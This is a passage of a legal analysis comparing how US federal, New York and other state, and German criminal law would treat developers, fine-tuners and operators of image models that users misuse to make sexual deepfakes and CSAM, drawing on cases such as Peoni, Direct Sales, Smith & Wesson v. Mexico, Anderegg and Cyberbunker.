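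His case is harder to judge if the description promises only realistic nudes. People can lawfully use such a file to draw invented adults, so a prosecutor would have to prove that he believed somebody would use it on a real person. Comments posted after publication could decide the case. Suppose users start writing about classmates and former girlfriends, and he replies to them. His original upload may have been innocent, because the belief has to exist when he acts. But if he then publishes an improved version, he is in much the same position as Russo was after a customer had sent him the photograph of cocaine.

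## Aiding and abetting a crime that was committed: United States law

US federal law has no general equivalent of the English offences in sections 44 to 46. Someone who supplies a tool for a crime that never happens has usually committed no federal offence, unless he was part of a conspiracy. If the crime does happen, he may be an accessory under section 2 of title 18 of the United States Code. As the Supreme Court noted in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), that section says a person who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence "is punishable as a principal", so a guilty supplier faces the same maximum sentence as the user.

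A prosecutor has to prove that somebody committed a federal offence and that the supplier took an affirmative step to further it, intending to make it easier to commit. The prosecutor does not have to convict the user first. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an accessory's conviction even though a jury had acquitted the man he helped of some of the same crimes. This could matter when investigators can trace a fake nude posted online to a model but not to the person who used it.

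The user's crime must be a federal crime. If a man in London uses an American company's model to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague, he breaks English law, but the company has not aided an offence against the United States.

### Knowing about a crime and wanting it to succeed

The usual test of intent comes from a counterfeiting case, *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold forged banknotes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. A federal appeals court overturned Peoni's conviction for aiding Dorsey's possession of the notes. Peoni knew that Regno might resell them, but he had no stake in whether Regno did. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accessory must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and try to make it succeed. According to NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers that filed a brief in *Rosemond*, every federal court of appeals has since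 adopted this test.

The facts of *Peoni* are useful to a base developer. Forged banknotes have no lawful use, yet Peoni, who sold them, was not an accessory to their possession by the person who bought them from his buyer. A general image model has many lawful uses and may be passed on more times before someone misuses it.

In 1940 Hand applied the same approach to merchants who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. He held that a seller joins a buyer's crime only by promoting it and making it his own, and that merely knowing about it is not enough.

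A seller can be criminally liable for supplying a buyer who breaks the law. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for conspiring with John Tate, a small-town doctor who was illegally distributing the morphine it sold him. Tate bought at least 30,000 grains a year, 300 times the most an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that doctors were using it as a source of illegal drugs. The Court now treats the case as a guide to aiding and abetting as well as conspiracy.

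The strongest evidence against the pharmacy was the size of Tate's orders. A publisher of weights has no comparable evidence about an abuser, who can make any number of pictures from one download and has no reason to download the weights again. An app operator does have such evidence, because she has records of how many pictures each customer bought. A fine-tuner who accepts commissions also has it if a customer sends him photographs of an ex-girlfriend and asks for a LoRA that can depict her.

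*Rosemond* arose from a sale of a pound of marijuana in which the buyers ran off with the drug and one of the sellers fired a gun. Prosecutors could not be sure that Justus Rosemond was the gunman, so they argued that he had either fired the gun or aided whoever did. The crime had two elements, a drug deal and the use of a gun in connection with it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that helping with either element was enough for the affirmative act, but that his intent had to extend to the whole crime. According to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Rosemond v. United States*, the government had to show that he knew in advance that a companion would use or carry a gun.

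Applied to image models, the first ruling helps prosecutors and the second helps suppliers. Suppose a user makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it online, which can be a crime under the Take It Down Act. The model helped him make the picture but not post it. Supplying the model can still be the affirmative act, because help with one element is enough. But a fine-tuner who expected users to keep their pictures private did not intend to help anyone publish them, and so lacks the necessary intent.

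In a footnote in *Rosemond*, the justices declined to say whether a gun-shop owner would be an accessory if he sold a weapon to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer would use it. Many publishers of explicit models may be in a similar position.

### Serving everyone on the same terms

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned suppliers with over a billion users. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under an anti-terrorism statute that allows civil claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain attacks. They alleged that the companies had long known that Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money.

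The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had not given the group special treatment, and the relatives could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal purposes. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that the Court considered knowledge and substantial assistance together, so a weaker showing of one requires a stronger showing of the other.

A prosecutor could use this sliding scale to distinguish image models from social networks. A social network contributes little to a nightclub shooting, whereas a model produces the illegal picture. Perhaps less knowledge is enough when the help is that substantial. This argument has some force in a civil case under the anti-terrorism statute but much less under section 2, because a large contribution to a crime does not show that the contributor intended it. The law firm Akerman reports that Justice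 Jackson joined the decision on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects", so the case may not settle much about products very different from a social network.

### Mexico's case against the gun makers

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these principles to gun manufacturers. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, with an exception for companies that knowingly broke the law on selling guns. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done so by aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not alleged enough to proceed. Although the lawsuit was civil, the Court applied section 2 itself, so the decision is an especially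 useful guide for model developers.

#### Supplying known offenders

Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But it doubted that continuing to supply those dealers could ever be enough by itself to count as aiding and abetting. Mexico itself alleged that the companies sold to honest and dishonest dealers on equivalent terms, whereas the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* had pressed a particular lawbreaker to buy more.

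The Court also found the allegation implausible. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to the dealers. Mexico did not name the dishonest dealers or explain how the manufacturers would have identified them.

A base developer is in a similar position if it learns that unnamed businesses have built nudification tools on its model and leaves the weights online for everyone. Its position is weaker if it sells commercial licences, since it then knows its licensees by name and deals with them directly. Even so, selling a standard licence to a nudification business might not make the developer an accessory. A prosecutor would have a much better case if the developer's engineers had helped that business produce more convincing fake nudes, or if its sales staff had offered the business a discount to help it expand the service.

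#### Lax controls

Mexico's second complaint was that the manufacturers had not banned bulk sales or sales from dealers' homes, and had not monitored what dealers did. The Court accepted that responsible manufacturers might well take such steps, but it called the failure to take them "passive nonfeasance", which rarely makes anyone an accessory unless they have a separate legal duty to act.

For an image model, the equivalent would be a failure to filter the training data or build in safeguards. That may be irresponsible, but it does not show that the developer wants users to commit crimes. Training a model on pornography and publishing it are acts, not omissions, as a prosecutor could point out. But selling guns is also an act, and the Court still required an intention to help the illegal sales succeed. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if a developer had removed a working safeguard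 because customers complained that it stopped them from making illegal pictures. A statute requiring safeguards would also change the analysis, because it would create the duty to act that is now missing.

#### Design and marketing

Finally, Mexico alleged that the manufacturers designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels. It pointed to military-style rifles, pistols with Spanish names (including one with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata), and serial numbers that criminals could remove. The Court answered that the rifles were widely legal and popular with ordinary buyers, that the pistols might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans, and that federal law did not require serial numbers that nobody could deface (FindLaw, 2025).

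All three features have rough equivalents in image models. Adults may want a model that renders nudity well for lawful pornography or figure drawing, just as ordinary buyers want the rifles. Advertising a model as "uncensored" may attract abusers, but also people tired of filters that block classical paintings. A watermark that users can easily remove resembles a removable serial number. In each case the developer's defence depends on having a substantial group of lawful customers, which the maker of a tool designed only to undress people in photographs would struggle to find.

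Mexico's complaint also did not identify a single illegal sale that a manufacturer had assisted, a weakness that a prosecutor could avoid. The Court therefore required evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", and Justice Jackson considered the lack of specific violations the complaint's main flaw. A criminal case about a deepfake would normally begin with one picture and one victim. If investigators also found the model on the user's computer, they could show which crime it had assisted. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person who published the model intended to help with a crime of that kind.

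### What Backpage did and FedEx didn't

Prosecutors usually have to infer a publisher's intent to help criminals from its conduct, because publishers seldom state this intent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, identifies three kinds of evidence by comparing two prosecutions. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified-advertising site that the department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements, and charged seven people who had created or managed the site. In 2014 the department had charged FedEx with distributing controlled drugs because the company delivered parcels for illegal online pharmacies.

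| Evidence of intent | Backpage | FedEx | What to look for with an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the help was | Staff removed incriminating words from advertisements and coached advertisers on rewriting them | It delivered parcels | Advice to individual users on making unlawful pictures or avoiding safeguards |
| Whom the help served | People selling illegal services, who were the only ones with a use for this coaching | Online pharmacies, on the same terms as other customers | Features that are of little use to anyone with a lawful purpose |
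| How far the business was shaped around crime | It pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist left | Online pharmacies were a small part of a large delivery business | Advertising, sources of revenue and internal messages about customers |

According to the indictment, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress all told FedEx that the online pharmacies' practices were illegal, and FedEx kept delivering for some of them even after their owners had been arrested. UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury. The judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove intent, and he asked to hear from two drug agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx but never told it to stop serving online pharmacies altogether. The government dropped the case four days into the trial.

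Backpage's chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted three others, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, whom it found guilty only of money laundering. The main charges were under the Travel Act, which makes it a crime to use interstate facilities with the intent to promote certain illegal businesses. Violating the Travel Act is a direct offence, not a form of accessory liability, but Just Security regards the intent required for each as similar.

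The comparison is a limited guide to the law because the government never explained why it dropped the FedEx case. The outcome is evidence of how prosecutors saw their chances, not a precedent. The three factors are still sensible and distinguish the people in the invented example fairly well. The base developer resembles FedEx. If a child-protection charity warns the developer about misuse and the developer changes nothing, the warning proves knowledge but probably not intent. The app operator is closer to Backpage, because she chose a business that depends on undressing people in pictures and could inspect every picture she sold.

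The fine-tuner could resemble either company. If he publishes a file for drawing realistic bodies and never speaks to its users, he has provided a general product. But if he answers a user who wants better results from a classmate's photograph, he is giving specific help to someone with an obvious unlawful purpose. Distributing the file for free removes the profit motive as evidence, but it does not protect him, because people can want a crime to succeed without being paid for it.

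The Justice Department has also said that it does not intend to prosecute developers solely for other people's misuse. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that contributing code to an open-source project is not criminal without a specific intent to assist crime. He was speaking to the digital-asset industry but described the law as technology neutral. His remarks closely match the case law on intent, but they do not bind courts or prevent a later administration from adopting a stricter policy.

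### When the user has committed no crime

A person cannot be convicted under section 2 of aiding a user who has committed no federal crime, even if there is clear evidence of intent. Suppose a fine-tuner writes that he hopes every man who downloads his file will use it to make a nude image of a female colleague. If a user does so and keeps the image to himself, he has not violated the Take It Down Act, because it does not cover private creation, and so the fine-tuner has not aided a violation of it.

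Sexual images of minors are more likely to involve an offence, but the Constitution complicates prosecution when no real child is involved. The leading example is Anderegg's prosecution, in which the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The government alleges that Anderegg added components to Stable Diffusion that enabled it to depict genitals. It concedes that none of the charged images show an actual child.

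The full opinion, available in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), explains why the government lost. Prosecutors first tried to distinguish *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 decision protecting possession of obscene material at home, by arguing that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state or national borders. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed them too. Prosecutors then argued that abusers could use artificial images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that investigators increasingly could not tell them from photographs. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002.

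The appeal judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 Supreme Court decision to current image models, but considered themselves bound by it. They noted that the Court had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and child abuse. But the government had mostly repeated its old arguments, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive.

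#### Making an image at home

The ruling protects only the possession of obscene images. *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the trial judge refused to extend *Stanley* to making such images, so a person who generates them privately on a home computer can still be prosecuted. Someone who supplied a model intending to help him do so could then be an accessory to the production offence.

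It is uncertain whether this distinction will survive. *Stanley* rests on freedom of thought and the privacy of the home, and a defendant could argue that typing a description into his own computer involves both. He could add that it would be odd for the law to let him keep a picture but punish him for making it. The government can reply that the Supreme Court has repeatedly confined *Stanley* to possession. The Court has refused to recognise a right to import obscene material for private use or to receive it from someone else. If the defendant's argument succeeded, suppliers would also benefit, because purely private use would no longer involve a principal offence for them to assist.

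Nothing in the charges suggests an accessory case against whoever supplied the model or the added components. Such a case would be difficult even if production remains criminal. People also use components that depict genitals to make lawful images of adults, so supplying one is weak evidence of intent to help someone depict children. The evidence would be stronger if the supplier had advertised the component for that purpose.

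#### The calls for Supreme Court review

Two of the three appeal judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They mentioned the argument that demand for artificial images might also create demand for photographs of real abuse, because researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. The government had not raised this argument, which would weaken the assumption in *Free Speech Coalition* that virtual images involve no real children.

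The case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In November 2026, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) urged the justices to clarify how the law of obscenity and CSAM applies to generative AI. For now the Seventh Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and another appeals court could disagree.

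State prosecutions may raise the same problem. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that a 20-year-old was charged with three counts of possession under a Wisconsin statute that covers virtual images. Prosecutors say he used an AI generator and photographs, and the defence has raised constitutional objections. If he altered photographs of identifiable children, *Stanley* would be much less likely to protect him, because the resulting pictures affect the interests of real children. A supplier's liability may therefore depend on whether the user altered such photographs or made wholly virtual images, even though the same model can do both.

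### States that punish helping without purpose

Some states have a separate offence of criminal facilitation for people who help with a crime without sharing its purpose. Congress has never enacted a general federal version, although a national commission proposed one in 1971. Article 115 of the New York Penal Law is the best-known example. Under its basic provision, a person commits facilitation if he:

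- believes it "probable" that he is giving aid to someone who intends to commit a crime;
- provides that person with the means or opportunity to commit it; and
- in fact helps that person commit a felony.

The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 364 days in jail. Heavier charges apply when an adult helps a child under 16 or when the user commits one of the most serious felonies.

This standard is much easier to meet than the *Peoni* test, since a supplier who regrets the crime can still be guilty. It also differs from the English offences in that the supplier need only think a crime probable, but is guilty only if his help leads to a felony. The felony requirement excludes many deepfake cases, because New York left its intimate-image offence a misdemeanour when it extended the offence to digitally created pictures in 2023. Someone who helps an adult share a fake nude of another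 adult therefore does not commit basic facilitation if the person sharing it commits no other crime. The state's main offences of promoting and possessing sexual performances by children are felonies, so a publisher faces more legal risk if users make CSAM that those offences cover.

#### Would anonymous downloads be enough?

Suppose again that each downloader has a 0.1% chance of committing an offence, independently of the others. If "probable" means more likely than not, the publisher reaches that level once enough people have downloaded the file:

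$$1 - 0.999^{n} > 0.5$$

The smallest number of downloads that satisfies this is 693. On this reading, a publisher who knows the rate and expects 693 downloads believes it probable that he is helping a criminal. If each downloader had a 1% chance of offending, 69 downloads would be enough.

The wording of the New York statute, however, suggests that the publisher must hold the belief about an individual. It refers to aiding "a person" who intends to commit a crime, and then to providing "such person" with the means. The publisher thinks each downloader is 99.9% likely to behave lawfully, so he does not hold that belief about any of them. A prosecutor could reply that the statute never requires the publisher to know who the person is. The individual reading is still more convincing, because otherwise the offence would cover large retailers, the same problem that the statistical argument raises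 in England.

The statute also requires that the recipient already intends to commit a crime. Someone who downloads a model out of curiosity and decides months later to make CSAM may not meet this requirement. The prosecution would have a stronger case against a fine-tuner who sends a file to one person after reading messages that reveal that person's plans. The fine-tuner has good reason to think a crime is probable and has given an identifiable person the means to commit it.

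Arizona and Kentucky require knowledge that another person is committing or intends to commit a crime. Tennessee requires substantial assistance and knowledge that someone intends to commit a specific felony. A prosecutor relying only on download statistics would have a harder case in these states than in New York. In deciding whether a defendant's help was substantial, North Dakota courts must consider whether his goods or services were readily and lawfully available from others. That would help a developer whose model is one of several similar ones more than it would help the only person offering a LoRA of a particular woman.

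### Is a file of weights speech?

A publisher could raise the First Amendment even if his conduct fits one of these offences. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A publisher would say the same of weights, which researchers study, modify and discuss. He could also compare an image model to a printing press, because people use the model to make pictures, and pictures are expression. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so the Constitution can protect the materials of expression as well as the finished work.

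The government would answer that nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code. A training process calculated the weights, and most people download them to run the model. The law can also regulate what software does even when the software is protected as expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for defeating DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

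Publishing weights probably has some First Amendment protection, especially when a developer publishes them with research explaining how they work. That protection would matter a great deal if a legislature banned open models because it disapproved of the pictures people make with them. It matters less in a prosecution under section 2, which applies to every kind of help, including written help such as giving a burglar the alarm code, and already requires intent.

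### Encouraging crime and assisting it

The Constitution gives more protection to encouragement than to assistance. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Free Speech Coalition*, quoted in the Law.co copy of *Anderegg*, the Court added that the "mere tendency of speech to encourage unlawful acts" does not justify banning it.

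Under these rules, an uploader may use the page where he offers his model to argue that everyone should be free to make sexual deepfakes. The page will rarely produce imminent crime, because strangers may read it months later. An American court would also be less receptive to the English approach to advertisements, as in the radar-detector case. The First Amendment does not protect advertisements for illegal transactions, but selling a customer a fake nude for private use may not be illegal where the business operates.

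In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouragement by reading it narrowly. Helaman Hansen had persuaded hundreds of noncitizens to pay him for an adult-adoption scheme that he falsely said would make them citizens. The statute prohibited encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to live in the country illegally, and Hansen argued that it covered a great deal of innocent speech, such as advice from a relative. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that "encourage" and "induce" had their specialised criminal-law meanings and so covered only soliciting or facilitating a particular unlawful act with the intention of bringing it about.

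Prosecutors can cite *Hansen* to argue that intentional assistance is not constitutionally protected merely because it takes the form of words or code, while developers can cite it to argue that intent matters. The Court upheld the statute by reading it narrowly, which suggests that an American version of the English section 46 would be open to challenge if it punished people for publishing information they merely believed someone would misuse.

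The closest case on published material is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin sold *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent the lawsuit and that *Brandenburg* did not protect detailed instructions given for the purpose of assisting murder. Paladin later settled.

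For a prosecutor, a nudification model is an even stronger case than the manual, because the model does most of the work of making the picture, whereas a reader of *Hit Man* still had to carry out the killing. But the publisher in *Rice* had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that it intended to attract and assist criminals. The judges warned that the First Amendment might well bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that somebody would misuse its information. The developer of a base model would rely on that warning and on the model's many lawful uses. Someone who fine-tunes a model and promotes it for undressing real women would find it much harder to rely on either, provided that the users he means to help are committing a crime.

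An uploader's promotional text may help the prosecution even if the First Amendment protects it. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech as evidence of motive or intent. Defending deepfakes on a download page is not a crime, but a jury may consider that opinion when deciding why the uploader published the file.

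## Accepting the risk of misuse: German law

In Germany, someone who helps with a crime can be guilty if he thought the crime possible and accepted that it might happen. He doesn't have to believe that it will happen, as sections 45 and 46 of the English Act require, or want it to succeed, as American courts require. German courts have limited when an ordinary service counts as criminal help, and those limits probably protect most developers of general models. Without them, the rule could make base developers guilty, since anyone who publishes a general image model knows that somebody may misuse it.

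### Helping with a crime under section 27

Section 27 of the German *Criminal Code* applies to anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. The helper faces a milder range of penalties than the person who commits the crime, whereas an American accessory faces the same maximum penalty as that person.

As in the United States, a distributor cannot be guilty of aiding a crime if no user commits one. Section 30 of the code covers some failed attempts to persuade other people to commit serious crimes, but not failed attempts to help them do so. A fine-tuner whose file nobody misuses could therefore be guilty in England but not under section 27.

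Section 184b, the principal provision on CSAM, covers producing, distributing, obtaining and possessing it. According to Schmidt's *Das Gesetz zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen bei den Besitzdelikten 184b StGB* (2024), the rules on possession cover realistic deepfakes as well as recordings of real events. Schmidt also reports that parliament cut the minimum sentences in 2024, to six months for distribution and three months for possession. The minimum for distribution had been one year since 2021, which made it a "serious" offence under section 30. The basic distribution offence no longer qualifies, so a failed attempt to persuade one person to distribute CSAM now falls outside section 30, though public incitement is a separate offence.

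### What it means to accept a risk

Under section 15 of the code, only intentional conduct is criminal unless the law expressly punishes negligence. There is no offence of negligently helping someone to make CSAM, so a developer who was merely careless is not guilty.

The difficulty is that German law counts conditional intent as intention. A person has conditional intent if he sees a result as possible and accepts it. If he sees the same risk but trusts that nothing will happen, he is only negligent. Suppose four people publish the same model with different thoughts about CSAM:

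| What the publisher thinks | Intention in Germany? | Belief under sections 45 and 46 in England? | Purpose in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody could try, but I trust the safeguards to stop him | No | No | No |
| Somebody may well do it, and I can live with that | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody will do it, and I am sorry about that | Yes | Arguably | No |
| I hope somebody does it | Yes | Not necessarily, but section 44 applies | Yes |

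Only German law treats the first two publishers differently. A court has to infer acceptance from what the publisher knew and did.

### A study by prosecutors and legal scholars

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of image models under these rules. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user makes CSAM, and listed features of the model and its release that could vary. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars then assessed the resulting scenarios separately, and resolved all their disagreements in joint discussions. The paper gives only the agreed answers, so readers can't tell which points were contentious.

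In the baseline scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model that produces realistic images. The developer applied state-of-the-art safeguards during training but kept no control over the model after release. The model's terms of use don't prohibit CSAM. The user deliberately generates CSAM on his own computer.

The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be an aider for supplying the means, but only if he acted with at least conditional intent. The experts consider this unlikely if the safeguards reduced the risk to a level that criminal law still tolerates. They don't define that level, but they recommend checking the training data for illegal material, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and testing it by trying to defeat the safeguards.

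German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the company cannot be guilty. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would consider the liability of its legal representative, not of employees such as programmers. This seems too generous to employees. Section 27 applies to anyone who intentionally assists a crime, and being an employee would not by itself protect an engineer who knowingly adapted a model for making CSAM.

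#### What changes the answer

If a third party modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the base developer is further removed from the user. If the base developer makes the changes itself, it remains responsible for both versions.

A model's stated purpose matters only when it points towards the crime. It makes no difference whether the developer intended the model for furniture catalogues or for advertisements with people in them. A description that mentions nudity can help to prove intent where other circumstances suggest misuse. If the description mentions CSAM, as those of some LoRAs do, the intention to help is clear.

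Missing or outdated safeguards can show that the provider consciously accepted the risk of misuse. Restricting a model to cartoon-like pictures does not fully remove that risk. A user who makes such pictures without meaning to spread them commits no offence, but the provider can't know each user's intentions.

An operator who runs the model as a service can monitor requests, update the safeguards or shut the service down. She may also learn of misuse, which can oblige her to act. Under the EU's hosting rules, she isn't liable for storing a user's CSAM if she doesn't know about it and removes it promptly once she does. She may be aiding distribution if she knowingly lets users share it through the service, and she may be guilty of distributing it herself if she sells user histories that she knows contain it.

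#### How much weight the study can bear

These conclusions are expert interpretation, and a court could disagree with them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal proceedings against the provider of a generative model, and there appears to be no German judgment on the question. Yet offenders are using freely available AI tools to make CSAM, according to n-tv's *Kindesmissbrauch mit KI* (2026), a report from Baden-Württemberg.

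The study's example of an unexpected prosecution is from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because the internet provider's customers had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. The case shows that a German prosecutor may be willing to test the law on a new technology, and that a conviction may be reversed on appeal.

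### When everyday help becomes criminal

The study omits a doctrine that a developer's lawyers would almost certainly rely on. Shopkeepers, landlords and tax advisers sometimes help criminals in the course of ordinary work. German courts call such help neutral and don't always treat it as aiding, even if the helper suspected a crime.

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for ordinary criminal cases, most recently stated the test in *1 StR 618/25* (2026). If the main offender's conduct is aimed exclusively at a crime and the helper knows it, the help is criminal. If the helper doesn't know how the offender will use the help and merely thinks a crime possible, he is normally not guilty. The exception is a helper who recognised such a high risk of crime that he was effectively making it his business to support someone visibly inclined to offend.

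The defendant in that case had found lodgings and vehicles for construction workers whom several firms employed off the books. These services are innocent in themselves, but he knew about the illegal wages, profited from the scheme, and used his past in biker clubs to intimidate workers and subcontractors. The court upheld the finding that he was guilty of aiding tax evasion and the non-payment of social security contributions.

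A base developer who thinks, "Somebody may well do it, and I can live with that," has conditional intent, but under this test he is normally not an aider. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that missing safeguards may show acceptance, and that acceptance makes liability possible. But a prosecutor would also have to show why publishing the model was not neutral help, which their argument leaves out.

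The exception for high risks is unlikely to cover a developer who releases an open-weight model, because it refers to the risk that *the person helped* will offend. A developer may be nearly certain that one of many downloaders will make CSAM without recognising a high risk that any particular downloader will. The judges developed the test for people who deal with a particular customer, so a court might adapt it to anonymous downloads. The current wording, however, favours the developer more clearly than the English Act does.

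The BGH also stressed that no kind of act is always neutral, and that judges must consider the full context and what the helper knew. A fine-tuner who advertises a LoRA for making CSAM cannot defend it as an everyday service. Safeguards also matter, because a developer who ignored specific warnings would find it harder to present a release as ordinary business.

#### Help that is useful for something else

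The BGH's panels disagree about whether help can be criminal if the offender also had a lawful use for it. In *4 StR 482/24* (2025), the fourth panel considered a construction manager who gave work to a subcontractor, knowing that the man didn't pay all his workers' social security contributions. It held that hiring the subcontractor, renting rooms to his workers and introducing him to a tax adviser were not aiding, because these were still useful to the subcontractor's building business apart from the crime. The panel treated helping him switch between companies to hide his offences, and keeping misleading records, differently.

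Eight months later the first panel rejected this criterion in the case about the off-the-books workers. It argued that people can use the same help in several ways, and that judges shouldn't separate an act from its social context. It pointed to an earlier case in which selling a cigarette-making machine had counted as aiding, although such machines have lawful uses. The panel also said that its case differed on the facts from the fourth panel's, so the dispute remains open.

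Developers would prefer the fourth panel's approach, but it gives them only limited protection. Under this approach, the help must have been useful to the particular offender apart from his crime. A model meets that test if he uses it to make holiday cards as well as CSAM. If he downloaded it only to make CSAM, it may not matter that thousands of artists use it too.

### How specific does the accepted crime have to be?

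Conditional intent must also relate to a reasonably specific crime. The leading case on internet services is the BGH's *3 StR 306/22* (2023), about a data centre called Cyberbunker. Its operators rented servers in a former military bunker to anonymous customers and promised to keep them online "no matter what". Users of three trading platforms on those servers committed 243,786 offences, mostly drug deals. The operators left about 80% of abuse reports unread.

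The court upheld their convictions for belonging to a criminal organisation, with sentences of up to five years and nine months, but it also upheld their acquittals on charges of aiding their customers' individual offences. To convict them of aiding an offence, the court required them to have recognised or accepted its essential features, especially the kind of wrong involved and whom or what it was directed against. They had not known at the time what their customers were doing, and had accepted only that somebody might use the servers for some crime. The judges refused to lower this standard for cybercrime and left that to parliament, which in 2021 had created an offence of running criminal trading platforms.

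A developer whom child-protection groups have warned about CSAM has a much more specific crime in mind than "some crime or other". The defence could reply that the Cyberbunker operators had also considered drug offences possible, and that this was not enough. The prosecution has the better argument, because a general image model can assist only a limited range of crimes and the warning identifies one of them. The prosecution would still have to address the issue of neutral assistance.

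### Do terms of use count against the provider?

The study concludes that a clause forbidding CSAM gives the provider no protection and may even help the prosecution, because it can be used as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it.

A provider can't use its terms of use to contract out of criminal liability, and users who want CSAM will ignore a clause banning it. The clause may prove that the provider foresaw misuse, but a negligent publisher who trusts his safeguards also foresees it. The clause is therefore little evidence that the provider accepted the misuse and, if anything, is weak evidence that it didn't. If the clause counted as proof of acceptance, a developer could improve its legal position by deleting it.

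The same problem arises with risk assessments. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, and that this work should identify CSAM as one of them. Such an assessment is good evidence that the provider foresaw the misuse, but what the provider did afterwards is better evidence of whether it accepted the risk.

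Cyberbunker's terms also excluded CSAM, along with terrorism. The BGH recorded this as a limit on what the operators were willing to host and did not treat it as a sign that they accepted CSAM, although no charge depended on whether they did.

### Is the last person to modify a model the most responsible?

This makes sense as a rough guide to who knew most about the user's likely purpose. In the invented case, the hobbyist who trained a LoRA on explicit photographs is a more natural defendant than the company whose model he adapted.

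But the order of modification is a poor legal test. Suppose one person trains a model to depict abuse and another converts the file so that it runs on cheaper computers. The first person made the contribution that matters, even though the second modified the model last. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues themselves say that courts must consider what each person contributed, and that anyone whose actions enabled the misuse may be liable.

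German law also does not excuse people simply because their help was indirect. The BGH accepts that someone can aid an aider, which sections 45 and 46 of the English Act exclude. Help can also count as aiding when it is given before the offender has decided to commit the crime. The distance between the help and the crime matters mainly because it makes intention harder to prove.

### Publication or download?

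According to the study, the safeguards have to be state of the art when the user first gains access to the model. For a service, this happens anew with every request. For a downloadable model, it happens at download rather than at publication. A researcher who published a well-protected model in 2024 could therefore fall below the standard in 2027 without changing the model. If she placed it in a permanent archive, she may be unable to replace the file.

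This is hard to reconcile with the *Criminal Code*, under which a participant commits the offence when he acts or, for an omission, when he should have acted. Someone who uploads a file acts when he uploads it. The Cyberbunker ruling also held that knowledge acquired later does not turn earlier help into intentional help.

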